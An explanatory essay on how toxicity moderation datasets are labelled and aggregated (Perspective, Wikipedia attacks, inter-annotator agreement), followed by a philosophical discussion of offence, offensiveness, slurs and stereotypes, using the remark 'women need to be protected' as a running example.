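# Is Toxicity Objective? Annotator Perspective and the Making of Moderation Datasets

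## What is a toxicity label and how is it made?

A toxicity label records a judgement that an online comment is toxic, not toxic, or somewhere in between. The judgement usually comes from an annotator, a person who labels items for a dataset. Websites receive more comments than their moderators can read, so engineers use the labels to train a classifier, a program that finds patterns in thousands of labelled comments and then scores new ones. The ground truth is the label that engineers treat as correct in training or testing. Annotators frequently disagree about a comment, and the ground truth then depends on how the makers of the dataset handle the disagreement.

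One widely used classifier is Perspective, a free comment-scoring service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 and will switch it off after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Google's launch post, *When computers learn to swear*, explained that the service scored a comment by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic. Those people were looking for comments that were "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion", which is the definition of a toxic comment in Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*.

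*Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) gives the remark "women need to be protected" as an example of a benevolent stereotype, a generalisation about a group that sounds kind but implies that the group is inferior. The remark is polite, so it is hard to call toxic under the public definition. But *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) reports that the annotators' instructions were worded slightly differently, covering comments that were rude "or otherwise" somewhat likely to make a user leave. Under that wording, a polite remark counts as toxic if it would drive some women out of the conversation, and the annotator has to guess whether it would.

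### Toxicity, offence, hate speech and harm

Toxicity is easy to confuse with related concepts such as offence and offensiveness. Offence is the feeling of being offended. The remark "women need to be protected" may offend one reader while another agrees with it. Offensiveness is a property of the remark, whatever is supposed to make offence warranted. Cercas Curry and colleagues describe offensiveness as moral outrage or disgust, which is a reaction and leaves open whether the remark warranted it. People do take offence at harmless remarks and overlook insulting ones.

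Hate speech concerns groups. The same authors use the United Nations definition, which covers speech that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. They extend it to subtle stereotyping, so it includes the remark about women, whether or not anybody minds it. Harm is a separate concept, and Rieder and Skop borrow an account of it from the legal philosopher Brian Leiter that includes defamation, the infliction of emotional distress and injuries to dignity. Harm need not involve offence. For example, a manager who believes that women need protecting may keep a woman off the better-paid night shift, and she may never learn why.

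Dataset makers do not distinguish between these words. *Large Language Models for Toxic Language Detection in Low-Resource Balkan Languages* (2025) defines toxic language by the emotional or psychological harm it causes. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), a dataset of Reddit threads in six languages, defines it as language that conveys hateful, derogatory or offensive ideas. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and related abuse and found that 23 had no stated definition.

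The categories annotators can choose from affect how much disagreement a dataset records. Annotators for the HateXplain dataset sorted posts into hate speech, offensive and normal. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), they disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. They also disagreed on 950 posts in the test set, but on 405 of those they split only between hate speech and offensive. A dataset with a single "toxic" label would have recorded those 405 as agreement.

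### From comment to decision

A comment such as "women need to be protected" has to be sampled before anyone can label it, and most comments in a random sample are innocuous. For *Ex Machina*, a study of personal attacks on Wikipedia's discussion pages, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) drew 37,611 comments at random and found attacks in only 0.9% of them, too few to train on. They therefore added 78,126 comments that blocked users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks, and 16.9% of these contained attacks. A more common method is to search for words associated with toxicity, which Wang and colleagues found in 73 of the 135 datasets they surveyed. Neither method is likely to pick up the comment about women, because it contains no slur and its author has probably never been blocked.

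If the comment is included in the dataset, annotators answer a question about it. Wulczyn and colleagues tested several phrasings of their question on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. That was sensible, but it also favours whatever people already judge alike. For Perspective, Jigsaw's crowd workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", with eight examples to guide them. They did not see the surrounding conversation, so they could not know whether the remark about women answered a question about shelters for abused wives or one about letting women drive.

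Workers in both projects had to pass a test on comments with known answers, and at least ten of them rated each comment. Wulczyn and colleagues had 4,053 annotators and acknowledged knowing little about them. This is common. Among the datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, 78 came without annotator demographics.

Say that three of the ten find the remark toxic. Aggregation turns the ten answers into the single value that the dataset stores. A majority vote gives the label "not toxic" and doesn't record the three objections, while averaging gives 0.3. Both are consensus labels, with one value per comment, and Jigsaw has published data in both forms. It released Wikipedia comments for a public contest, the Toxic Comment Classification Challenge, with a 0 or a 1 for the majority's answer, according to the catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software. Its later Civil Comments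 dataset, about two million comments from a defunct news-commenting platform, stores the share of annotators who object. If four of five do, the label is 0.8, as Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*.

The alternative is to publish disaggregated labels, which keep each annotator's answer. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) released all 382,500 annotations for 25,500 comments from Civil Comments, fifteen per comment. Anyone who downloads such a dataset can aggregate the answers differently.

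Wulczyn and colleagues then trained classifiers on either the majority vote for each comment or the share of annotators who objected to it. The models trained on shares did better, even at predicting the majority's answer, and the chosen model predicted the crowd's verdict about as well as three pooled annotators could. The meaning of a model's score depends on the labels used to train it. If the model was trained on shares, a score of 0.3 is a prediction that three in ten annotators would object to the comment. If it was trained on majority votes, the score is the predicted probability that most of them would object. Neither score measures how bad the comment is, and Rieder and Skop stress the same point about Perspective's scores, which express likelihood.

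Someone must then choose a threshold, the score above which the site acts. Wulczyn and colleagues chose 0.425, where the number of false alarms equals the number of missed attacks. At that threshold, 63% of the comments the model flagged were attacks according to the annotators, and the model caught 63% of the attacks. Sites that want fewer false alarms set a higher threshold. Coral, a commenting system for news publishers, set its default at 0.8. According to Coral's help page *Toxic Comments*, the software warns anyone whose comment scores above the threshold and offers a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, the software holds it for a human moderator, who sees the score and decides. A comment that scores 0.3 appears at once, so no moderator looks at "women need to be protected" unless a reader complains.

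By 2026, the annotator of training data may well be a language model. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 label nearly 26,000 German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants, at a cost of $28. Human labels for 3,800 comments cost $316. Classifiers trained on the model's larger set agreed more closely with the majority votes of human annotators on a separate test set. Similarly, in ToxiREX, a language model labelled 125,000 comments for training, and three people labelled each of the roughly 3,000 comments in the test set. People now label less of the data, but classifiers are still judged against their labels.

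### Agreement, and what it cannot settle

Dataset makers usually report inter-annotator agreement, how often annotators give the same label, as a sign of quality. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who label at random will sometimes coincide. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for this. Suppose that Ana and Ben each label the same 100 comments:

| | Ben: toxic | Ben: not toxic | Total |
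|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: toxic | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Ana: not toxic | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 comments, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each says "toxic" 30% of the time. If they did so at random, both would say "toxic" on 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the comments and both would say "not toxic" on 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes chance agreement 0.58. Kappa is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, divided by the most they could have achieved:

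κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when toxic comments are rare. If Ana and Ben each flagged one comment in 100, but not the same one, they would agree on 98% of the comments, yet their kappa would be slightly below zero.

Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha do the same for larger groups, and the figures for toxicity and related labels tend to be middling. Wulczyn and colleagues had an alpha of 0.45, and Hakimi and colleagues had 0.43 in their main round. For the toxicity question in ToxiREX, Fleiss's kappa ranged from 0.32 in German and Dutch to 0.60 in Turkish, which researchers conventionally call fair to moderate. The study of Balkan languages reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.87, but its two annotators were its two authors, who had agreed on a definition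 together and knew the videos the comments were posted under. Agreement also depends on how the question is asked. When Hakimi and colleagues asked about anti-immigrant hostility in a single question in their first trial, Fleiss's kappa was only 0.175. They then asked separately whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrays them negatively, and agreement rose to an alpha of 0.49 in the next trial.

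A kappa of 0.52 doesn't show that toxicity is subjective, because the counts in the table could arise in two different ways. In the first case, 45 of the 100 comments really are toxic, and Ana and Ben each independently recognise two in three of them and never flag a harmless one. Both flag 20 comments, each alone flags another 10, and neither flags the remaining 5 toxic comments or the 55 harmless ones. In the second case, there is no fact about toxicity, only Ana's sensibilities and Ben's, which overlap on 20 comments. The disagreement in the first case is error, which better annotators would remove, whereas in the second case there is no correct label for either annotator to miss.

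Arhin and colleagues describe an image dataset in which a kayak was labelled "dolphin". That label is clearly a mistake, and they doubt that a toxicity label can be called wrong as easily. But Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) note in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that annotators also disagree about plain photographs, such as whether a picture of a bird counts as a "bird". They argue that a ground truth can be missing because the task is underspecified or because reasonable people who understand the task still disagree. A low kappa could result from either, or from careless annotation.

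Telling these apart requires going back to the comments. Schouten and colleagues did this for 47 English comments that all three annotators had found to carry a toxic implication, leaving only disputes over what exactly each comment implied. The annotators had given identical answers on between 34% and 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After they corrected their slips and set aside answers that were different but equally right, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were between readings that each side accepted as legitimate. The annotators were reviewing their own work, which may have made them generous, but the raw scores had clearly combined several kinds of disagreement.

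High agreement is not a reliable sign that a label is correct, either. If all ten annotators had found nothing wrong with "women need to be protected", the dataset would show perfect agreement on it. But Cercas Curry and colleagues hold that a culture, not the individual reader, determines what is sexist, and they would say that all ten had missed a sexist stereotype.

Wulczyn and colleagues ended their study by asking "who defines the truth for the property in question?" The question has two parts. The first is whether toxicity has any objective basis, so that when three annotators call the remark toxic and seven do not, somebody is mistaken. The second is whose judgement a dataset should record, which dataset makers have to decide even if the first is unsettled.

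## Is a remark offensive because people are offended by it?

On the simplest account, a remark is offensive if it causes offence. We could then measure offensiveness by asking the people who heard the remark. This account would also remove the disagreement over "women need to be protected", because the remark would be offensive to the three annotators who minded it and inoffensive to the other seven, and none of the ten would be mistaken.

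But people sometimes take offence for no good reason. Stairs (2013), a philosopher answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers, recalled a meeting at which someone took offence because the speaker used "she" in place of the generic "he". Stairs saw nothing offensive in the remark. A remark can also be offensive without offending its target. If someone shouts "Hey" and a racial slur to get a man's attention, the man may not mind, perhaps because he is used to the speaker's bad behaviour. Stairs holds that the speaker has wronged him anyway, and compares the case to taking a swing at someone and missing.

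A remark or act is not offensive just because most people take offence at it. If it were, a civil-rights march would be offensive in any town where most people believed in white supremacy. In *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, Simester and von Hirsch (2002) have a similar worry that if widespread affront were all that mattered, the law could forbid begging as soon as enough people found it irritating. They also describe a man wearing a garish Day-Glo orange tie. A stranger who says that such ties get on his nerves has given the man no reason not to wear one. The man would have a reason if it were the objector's birthday and he knew how much the objector hated the colour, or if the two were stuck on a submarine together for three months, even though the dislike would be the same.

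Felt offence is therefore different from warranted offence, which people have good reason to feel, whether or not they do. The man who shrugs off the slur would be warranted in taking offence, but the person who objected to "she" was not. If "offensive" means more than "unpopular", it means that offence would be warranted, so a theory of offensiveness has to explain what warrants offence.

### Liu's violated norm theory

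Liu (2021), in *Toward a Theory of Offense*, starts from an incident of his own. On Saint Patrick's Day a group of drunk white students approached him and one asked his name. He gave his Chinese name, and the student bowed and greeted him in Japanese. Liu was slightly offended, and the obvious explanation is that he felt disrespected. This would make offence a relation between a person and an act that disrespects that person. But a white friend who heard the story later could take offence too, although nobody had disrespected the friend. Liu therefore adds a norm to the relation:

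> A person takes offence at an act only if they endorse a norm and judge that the act breaks it.

Liu and the friend both endorse a norm of racial equality, and both judge that the greeting violated it. A norm here is any rule that prescribes or forbids something. It need not be a custom, so a woman in a patriarchal society can take offence at unequal treatment even if she has never seen equality practised. She also need not be able to put the rule into words.

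The judgement in the second condition can be false. In another of Liu's examples, a white man asks his Chinese friend "Do you have a car?", meaning to offer a lift. The friend thinks he is suggesting that Chinese people are too poor to own cars, and takes offence. The norm against racial insults is a good one, but the question did not break it. Liu calls offence *fitting* when the act actually broke the norm that the offended person endorses, so the friend's offence is unfitting.

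Fitting offence may still be unreasonable. Liu's example is a white supremacist who takes offence at racial justice, such as a court ordering a whites-only school to admit black children. His offence is fitting because the order breaks a norm of white superiority that he endorses. Liu denies that it is *apt*, which would require a good reason to feel it, and that reason has to lie in the situation itself. If somebody paid Liu $100 every time he felt offended, he would have a motive to take offence more often, but the money would not make his offence apt.

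Liu separates the supremacist's offence from his own by proposing that offence is apt only if the norm behind it is universalizable, meaning that both the offender and the offended person can have reasons to accept it. The offender need not actually accept it. The student who greeted Liu in Japanese has reasons to accept racial equality, since race has no bearing on anyone's worth and he would not want to live in a society that discriminated against him. Civil-rights activists have no comparable reason to accept white supremacy. Liu applies the same test to a coffee purist who thinks everyone should drink coffee black and takes offence when other people add sugar and cream. The purist's taste gives nobody else a reason to drink it black, so his offence is not apt.

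### How much can universalizability explain?

The condition handles the coffee purist well. The supremacist is a harder case because he can answer both of the reasons that Liu offers the student. He thinks race does bear on worth, and he may be willing to live by his norm even if it counted against him. The moral philosopher R. M. Hare held that anyone who says "you ought" must be willing to apply the same judgement with the roles reversed. In discussing Hare, *Universal Prescriptions and Preference Utilitarianism* (2008) describes a Nazi so fanatical that he would prescribe his own extermination if he turned out to be a Jew, and asking him to imagine himself in his victim's place has no effect.

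Liu can reply that the fanatic still has a reason to accept racial equality, whatever he is willing to prescribe. That seems right, but then the reason is just that race does not affect a person's worth. If we accept this, we already know that the supremacist's offence is unwarranted and don't need to ask whether his norm is universalizable. People who deny it will also reject Liu's claim that the activists have no reason to accept white supremacy.

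Liu also considers a host who serves a guest food that her religion forbids. Her offence seems apt, although the host has no reason to accept her religion's rules. Liu answers that the host does have a reason to accept a more general norm, that nobody should offer people food against their religious prohibitions, since he would not want anyone to do that to him. But a supremacist can argue the same way. He can appeal to a general norm that nobody should flout other people's deepest convictions about society, and point out that the activists would not want anyone to flout theirs. This is a bad norm, because some convictions deserve no such protection, but it applies equally to both sides. Liu offers universalizability only as a necessary condition for apt offence, so he is not committed to calling the supremacist's offence apt, but he would need a further condition to explain why it isn't.

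*Offensive Conduct* (Narayan, 1990) suggests what that condition might be. It argues that a social convention can be part of a good reason for taking offence only if it passes a moral evaluation of what interests it protects and whether they deserve protection. The guest has an interest in eating without violating her conscience, while the supremacist has an interest in keeping other people beneath him. This test gives the right verdict on both, but it openly relies on a moral judgement, whereas Liu hoped a more formal test would be enough. Whether offence is warranted is therefore no more objective than the moral judgement behind it.

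### Whether a feeling fits and whether it is good to feel

Liu's description of the supremacist's offence as fitting is also doubtful. In 2000 the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against the "moralistic fallacy" of inferring that an emotion does not fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it. Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, sets out two of their examples. A widow might owe it to her children not to grieve, because her grief would harm them, but her husband's death is no less sad. And it may be wrong to laugh at a racist joke even though it is funny. For D'Arms and Jacobson, an emotion fits when its object has the quality that the emotion presents it as having, so the harm an emotion does is no evidence that it doesn't fit, just as the harm a belief does is no evidence that it is false.

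People can commit the fallacy about offence too. Telling a colleague that she would be happier with a thicker skin may be sound advice, but it has no bearing on whether the joke she minded was offensive. Likewise, it might help women if more people objected to "women need to be protected", but that would not make the remark offensive.

D'Arms and Jacobson's idea of fit also leads to a different conclusion about the supremacist. Fear fits what is fearsome and contempt fits what is contemptible, so offence presumably fits what is offensive. A court order to admit black children to a school is not offensive, so the supremacist's offence does not fit, and he is making a mistake much like holding a false belief. Liu reaches the opposite conclusion because, on his theory, offence represents only that an act broke a norm the offended person endorses, and the court order did break such a norm. That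 description seems incomplete, because the supremacist thinks the court has done something outrageous, not just that it has broken a norm he endorses.

Yao argues that one kind of moral criticism does bear on fit, because nobody can feel accurately without caring about the right things. This plausibly explains the supremacist's mistake, since his attachment to his own rank makes him see equal treatment as an insult. D'Arms and Jacobson resist this kind of view with the example of a brave warrior before a battle that must not be lost. They think it is best for him to be unafraid, although the situation really is fearsome. If they are right, a person of good character can fail to feel accurately, but it does not follow that the supremacist's feeling is accurate.

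### How much credence does offence deserve?

Sneddon (2020), in *Offense and Offensiveness*, argues that people usually infer too much from the fact that someone is offended. Sneddon calls offence a moralized bad feeling and explains offensiveness separately, in terms of symbolic value. A later article by Sneddon describes typical offence as a negative feeling that the person interprets as a response to something offensive. One of its examples is *Piss Christ*, a photograph of a crucifix in the artist's urine. Urinating on something is a conventional way of disrespecting it, so Sneddon is not surprised that Christians took offence. A viewer who does not mind the photograph can still recognise what it symbolises.

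If Sneddon is right about the feeling, the simple account of offensiveness is circular. A remark would be offensive if it gave people a bad feeling that they took to be a response to something offensive, which leaves "offensive" unexplained. People can also misinterpret the feeling. An annotator who has just read two hundred insults may blame the next comment for disgust that the earlier ones caused. Sneddon thinks genuine moral problems of offence and offensiveness are possible, but that we should expect them to be rare.

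The political philosopher Emily McTernan takes a more favourable view of offence. In *On Giving and Taking Offence*, McTernan (2024) lists three elements: perceiving an affront to one's standing, feeling estranged (often only for a moment), and tending to withdraw. Standing is social and concerns how a person thinks others should treat and regard them. Many of her examples in the Prindle Institute's interview *Taking Offense with Emily McTernan* are small. Someone jumps a queue, or buys a round of drinks and leaves out one colleague, and the offended person raises an eyebrow or lets a silence go on too long. McTernan argues that such reactions do some good when they come from people who have been getting less respect than others, because the reactions signal that the treatment is unacceptable and help to change the norms.

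McTernan does not defend all offence. A professor with an inflated sense of his own standing may take ordinary treatment as a slight. Because he perceives an affront, he meets her definition of taking offence, just as the supremacist meets Liu's. McTernan therefore also needs a further test to rule him out. Her test is equality, so she defends only offence that resists being put in an inferior position. This rules out the professor but leaves many cases open. McTernan denies that there is "one right answer out there in the universe" about how to treat people as equals. Cultures have different rules about how far one may intrude into other people's business, and several of these rules are compatible with equality. If so, annotators from two countries could disagree about whether a personal question is offensive, and each could be right about the norms at home.

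McTernan's defence of taking offence does not make offence good evidence that a remark is offensive, however. She sometimes prefers offence to anger, partly because offence demands less of the person who feels it. Bennett (2024), in *Should I get angry*, objects that this reason is only instrumental, since it concerns how demanding the reaction is and not whether the situation merits it. McTernan also says that people need not be right about the correct norms to take offence, since they are only taking part in a negotiation and others may disagree. This is a reasonable defence of offended people, but it weakens the inference that a remark is offensive because it offended them. One can agree with McTernan that offence is often worth taking and with Sneddon that people believe it too readily.

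How visible offence is also depends on the offended person's status. In a talk that the Harvard Gazette covered in *Why are you so offended?*, McTernan said that an eminent professor can make offence felt with a raised eyebrow, whereas a student might have to signal it much more strongly.

### Three questions for an annotator

A dataset maker could ask annotators "Did this offend you?", "Would it offend others?" or "Is it offensive?". These are different questions, and the same comment can get different answers:

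| Case | Did this offend you? | Would it offend others? | Is it offensive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man hears a slur of a kind he has got used to | No | Yes | Yes |
| A listener objects to a generic "she" | Yes | Probably not | No |
| An outsider reads news of a civil-rights victory in a white supremacist forum | No | Yes, most of the forum | No |

Annotators who answer "Did this offend you?" are reporting their own state of mind. If three say yes and seven say no, they do not contradict one another, so there is no error for a majority vote to correct. It is less clear who can properly say yes. According to Liu, a man can take offence at a sexist remark because it breaks a norm of gender equality that he endorses. McTernan, whom Bennett quotes on this point, thinks that people with no connection to the targeted group are mistaken in the object of their offence, and that indignation would be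 more fitting. A man who agrees with McTernan might answer no for "women need to be protected" even though he objects to it as strongly as any woman does.

An annotator who answers "Would it offend others?" is making a prediction, which a survey could check if the question specifies who the others are. An annotator can correctly predict that a comment will offend people and still think they have no good reason to be offended. Perspective's annotators made this kind of prediction when they guessed whether a comment would drive someone out of a discussion, though the definition doesn't specify who "someone" is. Their instructions let them call a comment toxic based on that guess alone, so an annotator could have applied the label to news of a civil-rights victory posted in the supremacist forum.

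Only the question "Is it offensive?" is about whether offence would be warranted, and on this question the three and the seven contradict each other. Liu's theory helps to locate their disagreement. Two annotators may both believe in the equality of the sexes but disagree about whether "women need to be protected" implies that women cannot look after themselves. Seeing the conversation might settle that, just as an explanation would settle the misunderstanding about the car. Two others may agree that the remark implies this but disagree about whether it is true, and context will not settle that. A yes-or-no label records both disputes in the same way. Asking annotators which norm the comment broke would distinguish some of these disputes, but not all, because people can take offence without being able to name the norm.

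The speaker might protest that he meant the remark kindly. Liu would accept an innocent intention as an excuse for a message the speaker never meant to send, but not for a sexist belief the speaker really holds, so kindness is no defence if the speaker thinks women are helpless.

Correctly judging whether a comment is offensive does not settle what a website should do with it. Liu imagines protesters from a marginalized group swearing at white supremacists. He thinks the supremacists may have good reason to take offence at the obscenity, yet the protesters may have done nothing wrong. McTernan worries that platforms that delete everything offensive also delete the arguments through which people change their norms. She mentions a user whom Facebook temporarily banned for writing "all men are scum" in a discussion of the #MeToo movement. An annotator could be right to call that comment offensive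 even if Facebook was wrong to ban the user.

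## Can words be hateful whatever the hearer feels?

Felt offence is an unreliable guide to offensiveness, so a dataset maker might prefer to label something that does not depend on anyone's reaction, and could start with slurs. *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs* (Stojnić and Lepore, 2025) describes slurs as expressions that denigrate people purely because they belong to a group. Instead of real examples, *Inflammatory Language* (Lepore, 2024) uses "mudblood", an invented slur from the Harry Potter books for wizards whose parents are not wizards. The neutral word is "muggle-born".

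A speaker can demean people with a slur without offending anybody. Liu (2021), in *The Derogatory Force and the Offensiveness of Slurs*, mentions a police officer who lost his job for calling the baseball player Carl Crawford "Monday", which was a secret slur for African Americans in Boston slang. People use secret slurs to insult a group without causing offence. Jeshion (2025), in *Slurs, Inflammatory Language, and the Specificity Problem*, gives an even clearer case. Two homophobic friends are alone with a man they believe to be gay, and one of them calls him a slur. The man barely understands English, has never heard the word and will never meet anyone else who knows it. Nobody ever takes offence, yet the friend has derogated him, meaning that he has treated the man as a lesser person because of the group he belongs to. Liu also points out that a student may take offence when a teacher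 quotes a slur to discuss it, even though the teacher derogates nobody.

Derogating people is therefore different from offending them. Philosophers disagree about what gives slurs their force, and only some of their theories imply that there is a fact about derogation for annotators to identify.

### Where a slur gets its force

Lepore observes that "Hermione is not a mudblood" is as offensive as "Hermione is a mudblood". This counts against the most obvious answer, that the word has a derogatory meaning, because if the insult were part of what the speaker asserts about Hermione, adding "not" would withdraw it. A speaker can also call Hermione a mudblood and add, without contradicting himself, that muggle-borns are in no way inferior. Jeshion defends the view that slurs express contempt as part of their meaning, without asserting anything derogatory. "Mudblood" would then refer to the same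 people as "muggle-born" but also express contempt for them, much as a speaker can by saying a neutral word in a contemptuous tone. Adding "not" would leave the contempt in place. A speaker could also use the slur and deny that the group is despicable without contradicting himself, because people can feel contempt for a group without believing that it is despicable.

Lepore once argued, with the philosopher Luvell Anderson, that slurs are prohibited words and that saying one causes offence because it breaks the prohibition. This explains why a slur can offend even inside quotation marks. Lepore now thinks that people prohibit slurs because they are offensive, not the other way round. The Russian Empire banned Polish and Ukrainian in the nineteenth century, but that did not turn Polish words into slurs. Liu also notes that "Monday" was derogatory although nobody had prohibited it.

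Bolinger, in *The Pragmatics of Slurs*, explains the offensiveness of slurs by the speaker's choice of word. Suppose everyone in a community knows that "mudblood" is associated with contempt for muggle-borns and that "muggle-born" is not. Someone who knows this and freely chooses "mudblood" signals that he shares the contempt. Similarly, a man who calls his mother "my old lady" in polite company signals disrespect for her, because he could have said "my mother". He sends the signal whether or not he means to and whether or not anyone notices.

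A speaker sends the signal only if they know the word is a slur and freely choose to use it. A learner of English who doesn't know that a word is a slur does not send the signal, and neither does a witness who has to repeat exactly what someone said. If the learner's hearers take offence, Bolinger calls their offence rational, because they had good evidence of contempt, but not warranted, because the learner did not endorse any contempt. An annotator who sees only a comment's text is in the same position as those hearers and can judge only what the evidence supports.

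In *Slurs, Neutral Counterparts, and What You Could Have Said*, Falbo objects that accounts like this one overstate the importance of neutral alternatives. Bolinger does consider a language that has no neutral word for some group, so its speakers have no choice to make. The offence must then come from something else, such as the whole community's contempt for the group or the literal meaning of a name like "swine-that-should-be-slaughtered". That seems right, but accepting it means conceding that using a group's name can warrant offence even when the speaker had no kinder one available.

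Lepore now argues, with Una Stojnić, that slurs offend because of their usual sound or spelling. Hearing or seeing them triggers bad associations that these sounds and spellings have acquired through history and culture. The main evidence comes from words that merely resemble slurs. Jeshion recounts two cases. In 1999 a white aide to the mayor of Washington, DC, described a budget with an old word for "stingy" that sounds like a racial slur but is unrelated to it, and a Black colleague complained. In 2020 students at the University of Southern California protested after a professor pronounced a Mandarin filler word that sounds like the same slur. Lepore adds that the Mandarin name Yáo can be offensive when written with a character containing the sign for "beast", but not with one containing the sign for "person", although the two characters sound the same.

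This is a theory of what triggers offence, and Lepore explicitly leaves open whether the offence is warranted. By Bolinger's standard, it was not warranted in either American case, because neither speaker had chosen a slur. Jeshion is not surprised that things that sound like slurs sometimes offend, and sees no need for a new theory to explain it. Jeshion also argues that the theory cannot account for the man who barely understands English, because the word has no associations for him.

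Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, argues that these sounds trigger bad associations because people recognise them as a particular word with a particular history. Typically, outsiders gave the group its name while oppressing it, and people who approve of the oppression have gone on using the name. Antony shows why recognising the word matters with a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A New York police officer told him that if he let Morgenbesser smoke, he would have to let everyone smoke. Morgenbesser replied, "Who do you think you are, Kant?", and the officer, who apparently heard an obscenity, took him to the station. The officer might have laughed if he had recognised the philosopher's name. People can be wrong about a word's history, unlike a hearer's reaction. Antony, for example, grew up saying "gyp" for "cheat" without knowing that it was a slur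 against the Romani.

Another view is that a slur is wrong because of the attitude it expresses, whatever its effects. If a man so bigoted that nothing could make him worse mutters a slur alone in his kitchen, he offends nobody and does not deepen his own prejudice. He still seems to have done something wrong, because he has endorsed an attitude that nobody should have. Someone who uses the slur only to fit in with racist friends endorses the same attitude without holding it. This view most clearly implies that words can be hateful whatever the hearer feels, but it assumes that the attitude is bad, and no fact about language can establish that.

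In *Contested Slurs*, Bolinger separates two parts of the case against slurs, the linguistic fact that they derogate certain groups and the moral fact that we ought not to derogate those groups. Some philosophers think, for example, that pimps deserve contempt. If they are right, a word could derogate pimps without the speaker doing anything wrong.

### Local facts and reclaimed words

A word can be derogatory regardless of how a particular hearer feels, but only relative to a community. Bolinger notes that taking offence at the word "refrigerator" does not make it derogatory, and that a slur remains derogatory even when the people who happen to hear it do not mind. There is, however, "no community-independent fact of the matter" about whether a word is derogatory.

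Some cases are hard because communities overlap. Bolinger imagines an elderly neighbour who praises "Orientals" for their work ethic. She knows that other people consider the word offensive, but she feels no contempt and insists that it is just what such people are called. If her friends talk the same way, it is hard to show that she is wrong about the word's meaning in her dialect. Bolinger compares her to Gus, a botanist who brings peanut brownies to his daughter's daycare and says they contain no nuts. Botanists don't classify peanuts as nuts, so Gus has not misunderstood the word, but he should have expected his listeners to understand it differently. The neighbour likewise has good reason to stop saying "Orientals", because she can expect many people to take it as derogatory. That reason depends on how the people she is likely to talk to generally understand the word, not on how a particular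 listener feels.

Such expectations can change quickly. Bolinger reports a preliminary analysis of Reddit comments from 2007 to 2015 that traced the use of "SJW", short for "social justice warrior". As the term became more common in forums hostile to the people it described, it spread to other forums, mostly in negative contexts. Partway through this spread, people in neighbouring forums could reasonably disagree about whether it was derogatory.

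Shared expectations, a word's history, a convention of meaning and a prohibition are all public facts about a community, and an annotator could be wrong about any of them. The associations that Lepore and Stojnić describe may be widespread, but they are effects on hearers. Theories based on public facts can still differ on whether a word is a slur. Antony counts "paddy wagon", a name for a police van, as a slur against the Irish because of its origin. Bolinger suggests it is arguably a dead idiom, because speakers no longer connect it with the slur "paddy". Two annotators who knew the term's full history could therefore label it differently.

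Reclaimed words test all these theories, because the same word can demean people when one speaker uses it and not when another does. Activists began to reclaim "queer" in the late 1980s, and in many places the neutral use is now dominant. Jeshion explains this by saying that the word has gained a second meaning while keeping the old one. Bolinger argues that a slur can signal different things depending on who appears to be speaking, because people associate different attitudes with different speakers. If slurring is wrong because it expresses a bad attitude, an activist who says "queer" with pride has done nothing wrong, since they express no such attitude.

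Reclaimed words are harder to explain by sound or history alone. A bigot and an activist can pronounce "queer" identically, and Antony argues that hearers react differently because they know what each speaker is doing. But the word's history is also the same for both speakers, and Antony accepts that reclaimed uses need a separate explanation. Anyone defending a theory based on prohibition would have to explain why some speakers are exempt.

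An annotator may therefore need to know who wrote a comment before judging whether it is derogatory. Perspective's annotators did not see the surrounding conversation, so they would often have had to guess which use of "queer" they were reading. Even members of the group may disagree about some cases.

### Sexism without a slur

The remark "women need to be protected" contains no slur, so theories of slurs do not settle whether it is derogatory. A speaker can still be derogatory in neutral words. Bolinger says that a polite racist who openly approves of oppressing a group warrants deep offence without using a slur. But the remark about women is less explicit than that, and annotators would need some way to tell whether it demeans women. Cercas Curry and colleagues propose that they look for a stereotype. Their argument, applied to sexism, runs roughly as follows:

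1. A statement is sexist if it contains a stereotype about people of one sex.
2. Which stereotypes exist is a fact about a culture at a particular time, and no individual reader determines it.
3. Offence is an individual's reaction, and only that individual knows how strong it is.
4. A statement can therefore be sexist whether or not a given reader minds it.

To support the second premise, the authors describe stereotypes as shared beliefs about what a group is like and ought to be like, and cite research that catalogues a culture's gender stereotypes. People usually know their culture's stereotypes even if they do not believe them, so an annotator could recognise a stereotype without agreeing with it or feeling offended.

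If the ten annotators live in a culture that stereotypes women as weak and dependent on men, and the remark about protecting women repeats that stereotype, then the remark is sexist. The seven who did not mind it may have reported their feelings accurately, but they would be wrong to say that it was not sexist, and a majority vote would record their mistake as the ground truth. The three who objected would be right, though not because they were upset. An annotator who recognised the stereotype without feeling upset would also be right.

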